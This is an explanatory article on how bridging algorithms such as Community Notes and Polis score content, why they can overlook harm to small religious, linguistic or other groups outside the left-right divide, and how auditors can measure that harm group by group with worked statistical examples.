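# Auditing bridging systems for harm to groups outside the main political divide

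## How bridging chooses what to show, and which groups it can overlook

Bridging is a method of choosing or ranking items by how much approval they get from people who usually disagree. The items can be fact-checking notes under social media posts, posts in a feed, or proposals in a public consultation. A simple vote count favours whatever the larger side likes, whereas bridging favours items that both sides approve of. In practice, the two sides have mostly been the political left and right. The best-known example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful.

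Suppose a small religious community prays in a language few outsiders can read. Someone posts an old clip of one of its services and claims it was filmed last week. A volunteer writes a note that gives the true date, links to the original upload, and adds a translation of the line the congregation is singing. The translation comes from an automatic tool and turns a traditional prayer into something close to a threat. Raters on both the left and the right find the note helpful because it corrects a falsehood and cites a source, so the note goes up. About a dozen of the several hundred raters belong to the community, and they object for reasons that are neither left-wing nor right-wing: they recognise the mistranslation and expect trouble at their prayer hall.

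The example is invented, but a bridging system working as designed could publish that note because of how it scores notes.

### The Community Notes score

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot under the name Birdwatch. A contributor can rate a note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which the system codes as 1, 0.5 and 0. It has no information about anybody's politics. It works out who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone, by fitting a formula that predicts what each rater will give each note. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the formula, which is still the core of the system:

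predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

or, for a rater *u* and a note *n*,

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- The global mean, μ, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- The rater intercept, *i<sub>u</sub>*, is one rater's leniency. Some people mark nearly everything helpful.
- The note intercept, *i<sub>n</sub>*, is the note's estimated helpfulness once the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint.
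- The rater factor and the note factor, *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>*, are positions on a single line with zero in the middle. If rater and note sit on the same side of zero, the product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they sit on opposite sides it goes down, and for a note near zero it hardly moves.

That line of disagreement is the *bridging axis*. A bridging system models it and rewards agreement across it. The raters on one side form a *camp*. Nobody labels the two ends, but Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model on the public data (212.9 million ratings by about 1.07 million raters) and interpreted the main axis as left versus right.

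In a made-up example, the global mean is 0.3, and two raters of average leniency have factors of −0.6 and +0.6. Note A has an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of 0.05, so the model predicts ratings of 0.72 from the first rater and 0.78 from the second. Note B has an intercept of 0.05 and a factor of 0.6, so the predicted ratings are about zero and 0.71. The second rater's predicted ratings for the two notes are similar, but only note A bridges the two raters, and its higher intercept reflects this.

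The intercept behaves this way because the program looks for the numbers that minimize the squared error between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large numbers. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty weight at 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors, so an intercept is penalized five times as much as a factor of the same size. When only one camp likes a note, the factors can account for the pattern with little penalty, and the intercept stays low. When both camps like it, only the intercept can raise the predictions for both, because any factor value that raises the prediction for one camp lowers it for the other.

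Under the basic criterion summarised in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a note is then published only if its intercept exceeds 0.4 and its factor is smaller than 0.5 in absolute value. The limit on the factor blocks notes that one side rates highly and the other rates as middling. Such ratings can push the intercept above 0.4 even when the note still leans heavily towards one side.

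The threshold for rejection also depends on the note's factor. According to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a paper presenting a dataset of notes, a note gets the status "not helpful" if its intercept falls below −0.05 − 0.8 × |note factor|. This threshold is −0.05 for a note at the centre of the axis and −0.45 for one with a factor of 0.5. Notes between the thresholds for rejection and acceptance keep the status "needs more ratings" and stay hidden from ordinary users.

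Most notes end up in that middle zone. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system, covers human-written notes that had either ten ratings or a decided status. About 10% were published and 9% were rejected, which leaves four in five undecided. Ten ratings is also the effective minimum for publication, and 54% of the notes still waiting have fewer.

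For practical purposes, the intercept determines which notes are published, with the factor as a check on it, even though the deployed system adds scorers for topics and for groups of raters, along with various filters. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this with an earlier one-axis refit. When they compared a random published note with a random rejected one, the published note had the higher re-estimated intercept 99.3% of the time. The factor alone did no better than chance (44%).

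Community Notes scores notes twice and removes some raters before the second round. Its documentation page *Contributor helpfulness scores* sets the threshold at 0.66, meaning that roughly two thirds of a rater's early ratings must match the notes' final status. In the 2022 version, this test and a similar one for note authors removed about half of all raters and ratings. The test is meant to keep out careless or malicious raters, but a conscientious rater who keeps objecting to notes that both camps like would also score badly on it.

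The designers chose a single axis for practical reasons. In 2022 the median note had only four ratings before filtering, and adding a second factor reduced the prediction error on unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. Wojcik and colleagues expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew. Four years later, every scorer in the deployed system still represents viewpoint with one number, although Andreou and Sirivianos report evidence for a second axis.

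The original evaluation also focused on party. In a survey of 15,935 Twitter users in April 2022, 64% found the notes the algorithm selected helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans. In an earlier wave, the new algorithm gained about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans over the older rule, which required 84% of raters to call a note helpful. This is good evidence that the method works as intended. But the questionnaire recorded age, gender, race and party, but not religion or language, so the results cannot be broken down for religious or linguistic minorities.

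### Polis and group-informed consensus

Polis is an open-source tool for large public consultations, which organisers in Taiwan have used to inform digital policy. Participants submit short comments and vote on each other's. The software then sorts the voters into clusters, called opinion groups, according to how they voted, and scores each comment by its *group-informed consensus*. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines the score in two steps. For each cluster, take the share of voters who agree with the comment, with a small adjustment for thin data:

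(number of agrees + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

The next step is to multiply the results for all the clusters. A cluster with no votes contributes a factor of one half, and the adjustment has little effect when a cluster has many votes.

Because the score is a product, one low value makes the whole score low. For example, a consultation might have clusters of 100, 80 and 10 people. Comment X gets 95, 76 and 0 agree votes from these clusters, so its score is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.08, or about 0.07. Comment Y gets 75, 60 and 7, so its score is 0.75 × 0.74 × 0.67, or about 0.37. Y ranks far above X, even though 90% of all participants support X and only 75% support Y. Ten people acting together have blocked a comment that nearly everyone else wanted. This is the purpose of the design, which the Computational Democracy Project describes as a counter to the tyranny of the majority.

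The protection depends on the ten people forming their own cluster. Suppose the software finds only two clusters and puts five of the ten in each. X then scores about 0.79 and Y about 0.55, so X ranks first even though no votes have changed. Clustering algorithms pick up the patterns that account for most of the variation in the votes, so they may never separate a small group that votes like its neighbours on most comments but differs sharply on two or three. The Computational Democracy Project itself cautions that the metric can vary significantly with the choice of opinion groups.

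An organiser can also name the groups in advance. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders and ranked statements by their lowest rate of agreement in any listed demographic group. A group counts if it is on the list, whether or not it votes as a bloc. They point out that when the list is long, a single low estimate, which may be wrong, can exclude a statement that bridges the main divide. They therefore accepted a second batch of statements through the Community Notes formula, which has no list of groups. The resulting statements had at least 84% support on every side.

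### Where bridging is in use

Notes are the largest application of bridging. Meta's *Community Notes* uses nearly the same rule as X, requiring people who have disagreed in past ratings to agree that a note is helpful. The scoring differs in its details. Meta calculates "helpfulness" and "consensus" separately and combines them into one score, according to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), which sets out Meta's questions to the Board, an outside body that reviews the company's content decisions. TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar features, according to Miller and colleagues.

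Bridging can also rank feeds, though so far this use has been discussed more than deployed. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) contrast it with ranking by engagement, where a post rises in someone's feed if similar users liked it, whatever anyone else thought. In their simple bridging version, the post that supporters of both parties like goes to the top and the most divisive one goes to the bottom. Bridging also helps draft collective statements, as in the peacebuilders' project, where a language model merged the highest-ranked responses into a short list for a final vote.

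The newest use of bridging is as a training signal for language models. Miller and colleagues describe an automated note writer that proposes 41% of all notes on X and accounts for 52% of those the public sees. One of the two models that draft its notes is a version of Grok, a language model, further trained on Community Notes data. A smaller model, trained to predict raters' verdicts, then picks the best draft from each. Human raters still decide which notes appear. But past bridged verdicts now shape which notes get written, and if those verdicts didn't reflect a group's objections, a model can't learn the objections from them.

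### Outside groups, affected groups and disparate harm

An *outside group* is a group whose shared interests or judgments do not match those of either camp, so the bridging axis does not represent them. The religious community in the example is one. Its members may well have ordinary political opinions, and the model will give each of them a position on the axis, but the axis does not capture their shared knowledge of the language or their shared exposure to the consequences. Typical candidates are groups defined by religion, caste, language, disability or gender identity.

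A group can be outside the main divide on some items but not others. Transgender people in the United States, for example, may side with the left camp on a note about a new law, but be almost alone in objecting to a note that publishes someone's former name, even though both camps find it acceptable.

An *affected group* is the set of people an item is about or is likely to harm, whether or not any of them rated it. An affected group is often also an outside group, but not always. American gun owners are the affected group for a note that misstates what gun owners do, but they lean right, so if they rate the note badly, the model will register a split between the camps. Deaf users can be an outside group on captioning and have no particular stake in a note about tax. Bridging is most likely to miss harms to an affected group that is also an outside group, especially if few of its members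 rate.

*Disparate harm* is harm that falls more heavily on one group than on others, whether or not anyone intended it. The mistranslated prayer is an example, because it harms one congregation considerably and most readers not at all. A note with a wrong date misleads all readers about equally, so its harm is not disparate. To show disparate harm, an auditor therefore needs results for more than one group and a measure of harm that does not come from the bridging score, because that score is what the auditor is examining.

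### What an audit looks for

The most obvious failure is showing a harmful item, like the note with the mistranslation. This is the easiest failure to find because the item is public and people can complain about it.

A system can also withhold an item that would have protected the group. Suppose a member of the congregation writes a rival note with the correct translation. Few raters can check it, so some skip it, others cautiously rate it "Somewhat Helpful", and it stays in the pool of notes that need more ratings. The cause may be the scoring rule or a shortage of raters, and the remedies differ. For small languages, the shortage seems to be the main cause. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 7.76% of Greek notes are published, against 10.85% of notes worldwide, but when they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. Only Hindi stayed below the global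 rate. X releases the text and ratings of both published and unpublished notes, so an auditor can at least look for such cases. The release does not include raters' religion or disability, so an auditor must find out some other way what a particular group thought.

The hardest failure to detect occurs when an item that concerns the group never enters the system. For example, a false rumour about a clinic might circulate in the community's own language. A note exists only if somebody writes one, and writers tend to focus on posts that many people see. X sorts candidate posts for its automated writers by how many users have asked for a note or otherwise signalled doubt, and the largest of those writers drops posts with low visibility because they are unlikely to collect ten ratings. This is a sensible use of volunteers' time, but a rumour confined to a few thousand readers may produce no note,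 no ratings and no entry in the public data, so an audit that starts from that data will miss it.

Researchers and reviewers have studied these failures by comparing results across affected groups, refitting the Community Notes model to look for disagreement beyond left and right, changing only the group named in an item, and re-running rankings with different raters or axes. Others have recruited panels from the groups concerned or audited language models and feeds that rely on bridged judgments. There are also case reports and official reviews, including a warning from the Oversight Board.

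## Why the bridging score does not register harm to a small group

In the example of the mistranslated prayer, both camps liked the note, but a dozen people who understood the language did not. A bridging score measures approval within each camp. Members of an outside group are split between the two camps, so the calculation averages their objections with far more ratings from other people in each camp.

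### A thousand raters, forty of them affected

Suppose 1,000 people rate a note, 500 in each camp. Forty of them belong to an outside group, with 20 in each camp. The note harms this group, and only 10% of its members rate it helpful, compared with 80% of everyone else in each camp.

In each camp, 384 of the 480 non-members and 2 of the 20 members rate the note helpful, which is 386 out of 500, or 77.2%. If the members had rated it like everybody else, the figure would have been 80%. Near-unanimous rejection by the people concerned therefore lowers the share of helpful ratings by 2.8 percentage points.

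*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to turn such rates into a single score. One takes the lowest rate in any camp, and the other multiplies the rates together, as Polis does. The table applies both rules to the note and to variations on it.

| Who objects | Camp A | Camp B | Overall | Lower rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
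| No group in particular | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.800 | 0.640 |
| The 40 members, split evenly between camps | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 0.772 | 0.596 |
| The 40 members, all in camp A | 74.4% | 80% | 77.2% | 0.744 | 0.595 |
| Mostly camp B | 95% | 59.4% | 77.2% | 0.594 | 0.564 |

The last three notes have the same overall approval, and the one that divides the camps scores worst under either rule. A 36-point gap between the camps lowers a note's score more than a 70-point gap between the outside group and everyone else. Designers of a bridging system want this when the danger is partisan capture, but it also means that a note can score higher if it offends nearly all of a small group than if it mildly annoys one side.

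Moving all 40 members into one camp hardly changes the product, because a larger fall in one camp replaces two smaller ones. The lower rate falls twice as far, from 80% to 74.4%, but is still well above the partisan note's 59.4%.

The general formula is short. If *p* is the approval rate among non-members, *q* the rate among members and *s* the members' share of the camp, then

camp's approval rate = *p* − *s* × (*p* − *q*)

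When the group makes up 4% of raters (*s* = 4%), even if every member rejects the note, the rate falls only to 76.8% and the product to 0.590. About 70 of the 1,000 raters would have to be members, objecting at the same 90% rate, to lower the product as much as the partisan split does.

Small differences can still matter when a system ranks items. Suppose 77% of all raters, members included, find a rival note helpful. Its product is 0.593, so it ranks just below the note that 90% of the members rejected.

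Community Notes doesn't calculate a rate for each camp, but its formula leads to a similar result. If the global mean is 0.3, raters are of average leniency, and the camps sit at equal distances on either side of zero, then a note's intercept is roughly its average rating minus the global mean when its factor is near zero. The harmful note's factor stays near zero because both camps rate it alike. Its intercept is about 0.50 if the small group's members rate like everyone else and 0.47 if they object, and both are above the 0.40 required for publication. If the members object to many notes, the model may also lower their rater intercepts, as it does for raters who are strict in general. It then predicts low ratings from them, so each further objection lowers a note's intercept less.

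If the system counts the group as a third camp, like the ten-person cluster in the Polis example, the product becomes 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.10, or 0.064, and the lowest rate becomes 10%. Revel and colleagues point out that the choice of groups strongly affects which content people see.

### When the disagreement lies on a missing axis

A bridging system can miss harm to a small group for three reasons: its axis does not represent the disagreement, the affected people are not among its raters, or its rating question isn't about harm. The system's own ratings can reveal only the first problem.

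The 40 members in the example all rated the note honestly, but the model had no way to represent what they had in common. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a more severe case, in which some people on the left and some on the right share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, so content that expresses the prejudice bridges the political divide. They conclude that bridging may be too neutral a goal, and that designers may need extra constraints on which bridges to encourage.

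An auditor who has only the ratings can find some trace of the missing axis, but only by looking across many notes. In the example, 228 people reject the note. Of these, 36 are members of the group and 192 are non-members who dislike it for other reasons, and the auditor can't tell them apart from that note's ratings alone. If the same few dozen people keep rejecting notes that the model predicted they would like, and their positions on the bridging axis don't explain it, their ratings contain a pattern that the model has left out.

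This works only if enough members of the group rate the same notes. The median note in Andreou and Sirivianos's data has 37 ratings. A group that supplies 4% of all ratings would contribute one or two of them, and that few low ratings could come from anybody. Even a clear pattern doesn't identify the people behind it. They might be a religious minority that recognises a slur, or promoters of a worthless cryptocurrency who vote down every warning about it. To tell these apart, the auditor has to read the notes and find out something about the raters.

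### When the affected people are not among the raters

Without the 40 members, the remaining 960 raters in the example approve the note at 80% in both camps, and its product rises from 0.596 to 0.640. The harm is the same, but the score is higher because the people who objected are no longer among the raters.

A group may be missing because few of its members use the platform, or because they can't read the language of the note. The system's rules can also lead people to leave or to go along with the rest. In September 2022, Community Notes began to base contributors' right to write notes on how well their past ratings matched final outcomes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, refitted the model week by week around that change. The share of raters on the smaller side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre.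 Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between a rater's viewpoint and the ratings they gave fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Posts on controversial topics also received relatively fewer notes.

They interpret this as strategic conformity, in which contributors began to rate as they expected the outcome to go. Contributors who were already active moved further than those who joined after the change, which suggests that newcomers alone don't explain the shift. But a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as Twitter's change of ownership that October. The minority in the study is the smaller camp on the modelled axis, not an outside group. The same incentive should apply to outside groups, but whether their members respond in the same way is unknown.

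Some bridging systems don't use human raters. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes an experimental feed ranker for X, Facebook and Reddit that used a language model to judge whether a post would be "valuable, interesting, and engaging" to the average Republican and to the average Democrat. A post counted as bridging if it scored at least 3 for both. Nobody systematically validated the model's scoring. Even perfectly accurate scores would have left out people whose reactions differ from both averages, because the ranker had no score for them.

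Analyzing the ratings cannot recover opinions that people never gave, so the auditor has to identify the affected people and obtain their judgment separately.

### When the question is not about harm

Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, which Wojcik and colleagues explain as whether it provides useful context or clarification about the post. This is a sensible way to judge a correction, but a note that helps most readers can still be dangerous to a few people.

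Suppose 70% of the congregation's members rate the note "Helpful" because it gets the date right and shows that the video is old, although 90% expect the translation to bring trouble to their prayer hall. Each camp's approval is then 79.6%. Adding a third camp for the group wouldn't help much, because its 70% approval would look like ordinary, slightly lukewarm support. The members have answered the question truthfully, but nobody has asked them whether they expect trouble.

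Members of the group may also rate a note unhelpful when it does no harm, because it is badly written or because it corrects a flattering falsehood about their own community. A low rating from the affected group is therefore a reason to look for harm, but does not measure it. To measure harm, the auditor needs either evidence of what happened after the note appeared or answers to a different question, such as whether the note exposes someone to danger or repeats a false claim about the group.

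### Would more axes solve the problem?

If the problem is that the model has only one axis, its designers could add more, starting with the second axis for which Andreou and Sirivianos found evidence. This could work for a large outside group that disagrees with others on many topics, but the smaller a group is and the narrower its concerns, the less likely it is that an added axis will represent it.

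This follows from how such models choose their axes. They look for whatever most improves the prediction of ratings overall. On a single note, separating a group's ratings from everyone else's reduces the average squared error by

*s* × (1 − *s*) × (*p* − *q*)²

where *s* is the group's share of the ratings. For the 40 members this is 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.7², or about 0.019. Two equal camps with the same 70-point gap would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7², or about 0.123, which is more than six times as much. And political disagreement affects a great many notes, whereas the group may differ from its neighbours on very few.

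Suppose 2% of all notes concern the group and its members react to each of them as strongly as in the example. An axis that captured their disagreement perfectly would reduce the average squared error over all notes by about 0.0004. With two axes, Andreou and Sirivianos measured a typical prediction error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.2899 on ratings that the model had not seen. The group's axis would lower it to about 0.2893, an improvement of less than 0.0007. When they added a third axis, the error fell by 0.0008, but they considered the gain marginal and kept two. By that standard, a designer would reject an axis that represented the group's objections perfectly. The decision would be statistically reasonable because the axis would barely improve the average prediction, which isn't designed to show a large improvement for about 40 people on 2% of notes.

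Another axis would capture the largest remaining pattern in the ratings, which might concern sport or regional news. Polis has a similar limit. According to Ovadya and Thorburn, it compresses all the votes into two dimensions before sorting people into two to five clusters. A disagreement lost in the compression can't produce a cluster.

Even if the group got its own axis, the axis would not protect members unless the publication rule used it, and Community Notes publishes mainly on the note intercept. Suppose the new axis places the 40 members far from zero and everyone else close to it. The model can then attribute the members' low ratings to their viewpoint, and the note's intercept rises from 0.47 back to 0.50. Modelling the objection better has made the note slightly *more* publishable. This needn't happen with every axis. In Andreou and Sirivianos's refit, the intercepts were much the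 same with one axis as with two. They conclude that the present rule would still not publish the notes that split raters on the second axis.

To protect the group, the system would have to require agreement across every axis. Andreou and Sirivianos observe that this is stricter than the current rule, while requiring agreement on any one axis is more permissive, and they leave the choice open. The stricter version would stop the harmful note in the example, but it would also publish fewer notes and give a veto to any small group that votes together, including the cryptocurrency promoters. Of the ten topics Andreou and Sirivianos examined, scams and fraud had the highest publication rate, at 27.2%, because both camps recognise fraud. People who profit from fraud could use a veto to block those notes.

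Designers can avoid the size problem by naming the group in advance and comparing its approval rate directly, as Konya and colleagues did with their list of demographic groups. They then need to know who belongs to the group and have enough ratings from its members to estimate the rate. Neither naming the group nor adding an axis helps if the members don't rate, or if the question they answer is unrelated to the harm.

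### Bridging compared with other ways of counting

Defenders of bridging can make a good case that any way of combining ratings overlooks somebody. A simple majority vote would publish the harmful note with 77.2% approval, and it wouldn't distinguish that note from the one that divides the camps. For comparison, Revel and colleagues define ranking by engagement as counting the users who approve of an item. This gives the harmful note a score of 772 and ranks it above any item that fewer people approved of, whoever those people were.

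Bridging sometimes protects a small group when these rules don't. Suppose the camps have 900 and 100 members, and all 40 members of the outside group are in the smaller one. Approval in that camp falls to 52%, and the product falls from 0.640 to 0.416, although overall approval is still 77.2%. The group is protected because it makes up a large part of a camp that the system already counts. It would lose this protection if its members were spread in proportion across both camps.

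Critics have worried about minorities since bridging was first proposed for feeds. Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, argued that a system optimised for bridging could soften or silence dissenting views, and that an algorithm whose decisions can't be explained risks violating protections for minority groups. He offered no measurements, and his point about explanation applies to engagement ranking too. Ovadya and Thorburn reply to critics in roughly the same way, saying that the risks of bridging have to be weighed against those of existing systems, which rarely receive the same scrutiny. This is a fair argument for trying bridging, but it doesn't settle the empirical question of whether bridging does less harm to any particular outside group.

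*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) provides some evidence from a direct comparison. Several rules each used the same votes to choose a small set of opinions about protest from online discussions among Americans. The paper counts how many people each set left unrepresented, meaning that they approved of none of the chosen opinions. On the controversial questions, choosing by engagement did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. Bridging consistently left fewer people unrepresented than engagement did. Rules designed for proportional representation usually did better still, especially when the set contained only two or three opinions. The findings held on a second dataset, from a virtual citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom.

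This gives the defence limited support. The groups in the American data were five self-described political leanings, from very liberal to very conservative, so the comparison doesn't cover religion, caste or disability. It also measured whether people found something they liked in the chosen set, and someone who did could still be harmed by another opinion in it.

Proportional representation has the same limits as a remedy. Its basic guarantee, *justified representation*, applies when a system selects *k* items for *n* users. In every group of at least *n*/*k* users who all approve of some item in common, at least one member must approve of something in the selection. The system needs no demographic labels, because the votes define the groups. In an example from Revel and colleagues with six users and three places, the three comments with the best bridging scores represent only two of the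 users, while a selection that satisfies the guarantee also represents the other four. With 1,000 users and five places, however, the guarantee covers only groups of at least 200. The 40 members would qualify only if the system had at least 25 places to fill. Even then, the guarantee would ensure only that at least one of them approved of something in the selection, which could still include the harmful item. The guarantee also does not protect them when the decision is whether to publish one particular note.

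A comparison that could settle the matter would begin by applying several rules to the same items and ratings, as Hafid and colleagues did. The rules should include a majority vote, engagement, bridging between left and right, and bridging that also counts the outside group as a camp. Each rule should select the same number of items, since a rule that selects almost nothing will also select little that is harmful. People from the affected group would then judge which items were harmful and which rejected items would have protected them, without knowing which rule had selected which items.

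The evaluation would need a measure of harm that doesn't shrink with the size of the group, or it would have the same problem as the score. The coverage measure in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) is one model, because it counts every faction equally. In the paper's toy example, four factions have five, four, two and two members, and a statement represents only the two largest. The statement reaches nine of the thirteen people, or 69%, but its coverage is 50% because it represents two of the four factions. An auditor could count harm in the same way, with a separate rate for each affected group.

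If left–right bridging showed the group fewer harmful items and withheld fewer protective ones than majority voting and engagement ranking, the defence of bridging would hold for that group, and improving bridging would be better than replacing it. But if naming the group in the score reduced the harm further, with little loss of helpfulness to other readers, the weakness of majority voting would be a poor reason to keep left–right as the only axis.

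## How to compare a bridged system's results across affected groups

To compare results across affected groups, an auditor must compute the same measure separately for each group, which is usually called *stratified evaluation*. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count and finding enough cases.

### Setting up the comparison

The auditor first chooses a unit of analysis, which can be a note on Community Notes, a post in a ranked feed, or a language model's verdict. The choice affects the results. If one false post about a clinic attracts six notes, the episode counts six times in an audit of notes but once in an audit of posts.

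Each unit then needs a label for the group it affects, or several labels if it affects several groups. Grouping by rater instead would measure what members of a group thought of the notes they rated, and would leave out every note that no member rated. Labelling units also means people don't have to disclose their religion or disability. Ideally, two people label each unit independently, without knowing whether the system published it. A keyword search is a quick first pass, but it will miss coded insults and posts in the community's own language.

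Harm has to be judged independently of the bridging ratings. The judges can be members of the group or people with relevant expertise, such as translators, and they shouldn't know the note's status. They decide whether the note exposes members of the group to danger or repeats a false claim about them, and whether it corrects or warns about something that does. A note is *harmful* if the first answer is yes, and *protective* if only the second is. Under this rule, a note with the right date but a dangerous mistranslation counts as harmful. Other rules are possible, but the auditor should choose one before seeing any results.

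About 10% of notes are published, so a random sample of 500 notes contains only about 50 published ones. The auditor can instead draw 250 published and 250 unpublished notes, then weight each published note by 0.2 and each unpublished note by 1.8 to restore the true proportions.

### The measures

Four rates cover the failures that an audit looks for. The auditor computes each of them separately for every group:

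- publication rate = notes shown / all notes about the group
- harmful-shown rate = harmful notes shown / all harmful notes about the group
- protective-withheld rate = protective notes withheld / all protective notes about the group
- never-noted share = posts that needed a note and never got one / all posts about the group that needed a note

The publication rate is the easiest measure to compute because it requires no judgment of harm. That also makes it the least informative, since a low rate may only mean that the notes were bad. The never-noted share requires a sample of posts from outside the notes data, which members could collect from the channels they read.

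For a model that judges items, the equivalent error rates are the share of harmful items it approves and the share of protective items it rejects. Here too, the right answers must come from the independent judges, because a model trained on bridged verdicts could score 100% against those verdicts while repeating every mistake in them.

The invented figures below compare a small religious community with a larger group.

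| Measure | Small community | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Publication rate | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
| Harmful-shown rate | 12 of 300 (4%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Protective-withheld rate | 460 of 500 (92%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Never-noted share | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 600 of 1,500 (40%) |

The community has a lower harmful-shown rate but a higher protective-withheld rate. Both results could occur because the system publishes very few notes of any kind about the community, perhaps because few raters can check them. In that case, an auditor who reported only the harmful-shown rate would make the system look good just because it published few notes.

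The comparison also depends on the denominator. Of the 60 published notes about the community, 12 (20%) are harmful, compared with 12.5% for the other group. So although the system publishes a smaller share of the harmful notes about the community, a published note about the community is more likely to be harmful than one about the other group.

Whether these gaps are larger than chance would produce depends on the sample. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between two rates is

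(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

The harmful-shown rate differs by 6 percentage points (interval 1.3 to 10.7), and the protective-withheld rate differs by 12 points (interval 8 to 16). The share of published notes that are harmful differs by 7.5 points, but the interval runs from −3.8 to 18.8, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

The best-known real case of conflicting measures is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) re-examined data on 6,781 defendants. Earlier work had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have a high-risk score. The tool's makers replied that a high-risk score was no less accurate for black defendants. Both claims are correct because they use different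 denominators, the first being people who didn't reoffend and the second being people with high scores.

An auditor can also express a gap as a ratio, but the ratio depends on which outcome is counted. The community's protective-withheld rate is 1.15 times the other group's, which sounds minor. However, the share of protective notes shown is 8% for the community and 20% for the other group, a ratio of 0.4. That would fail the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a favourable rate below 80% of the best-off group's as a warning sign. Reporting each group's underlying rates is safest, because a gap alone can also mislead if a system closes it by showing more harmful notes about everybody else.

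An auditor can't tell what caused any of these gaps from the gap alone. Adjusting for the number of ratings can shrink or even reverse a gap, as it did for Greek notes.

### How many judgments an audit needs

Suppose 80% of non-members and 70% of members consider a note acceptable, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is

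*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

which is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. If the group makes up 4% of a random sample of raters, the auditor needs about 7,300 raters to get 290 members. The formula assumes two groups of equal size, though, and a random sample that large would contain about 7,000 non-members. With everyone else as the comparison group, about 170 members are enough, which means about 4,250 raters. Recruiting members directly is far cheaper than either.

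Detecting a large gap takes far fewer people. In the prayer example, a dozen members objected. If 12 members rate a note and only one approves, the 95% interval for approval in the whole community runs from about 1.5% to 35%, far below the 80% approval among everyone else. This assumes the 12 are typical of the community. For a harm as blatant as the mistranslation, choosing a dozen typical members matters more than finding thousands, because people who happened to see a note and felt strongly enough to rate it may not be typical.

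The same formula applies to notes. Detecting the table's difference between 4% and 10% takes about 280 harmful notes per group. If 30% of the notes about the community are harmful, the judges have to read about 930 of them to find 280 harmful ones.

These numbers hold only if every judgment is independent. If 29 members each judge ten notes, the auditor has 290 judgments, but a strict member tends to be strict on all ten. With a correlation of 0.2 between judgments by the same person, the effective sample size is 290 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 104. Several notes on one post cause the same problem. A common solution is the *bootstrap*, which recomputes the result on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. The auditor has to resample people or posts, keeping all the judgments for each one together, instead of resampling single judgments.

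### Testing many groups

An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no group is treated differently. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group is tested at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it raises the sample needed to detect a difference between 80% and 70% from 290 to about 550 people per group. Small groups can rarely supply that many people, so a strict correction mainly reduces the chance of finding harm to them.

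The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It ranks the 20 *p*-values from smallest to largest, where a *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. It then finds the largest *p*-value that is at most its rank times 0.25%, and flags every group with that *p*-value or a smaller one. This limits the expected share of flags that are false to 5%.

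Cherian and Candès recommend different standards for different claims. They use the bootstrap to *certify* that a system treats groups acceptably, with bounds that hold for all groups at once. They use Benjamini–Hochberg to *flag* groups with a problem, because they consider a false flag less damaging than a false certificate. The same reasoning applies to harmful notes, since a false flag takes up some of the investigators' time, while a false certificate could end the inquiry. Their proof for flagging also covers overlapping groups if the outcome is binary, such as whether a system shows a note. The proof assumes that the auditor knows the target rate for comparison, but in their experiments the procedure kept false flags below the limit even when it had to estimate the target. In the COMPAS data, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five points above average and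 flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

*Partial pooling* deals with noisy estimates by moving each group's rate towards the average:

pooled rate = *w* × group's own rate + (1 − *w*) × average rate, with *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

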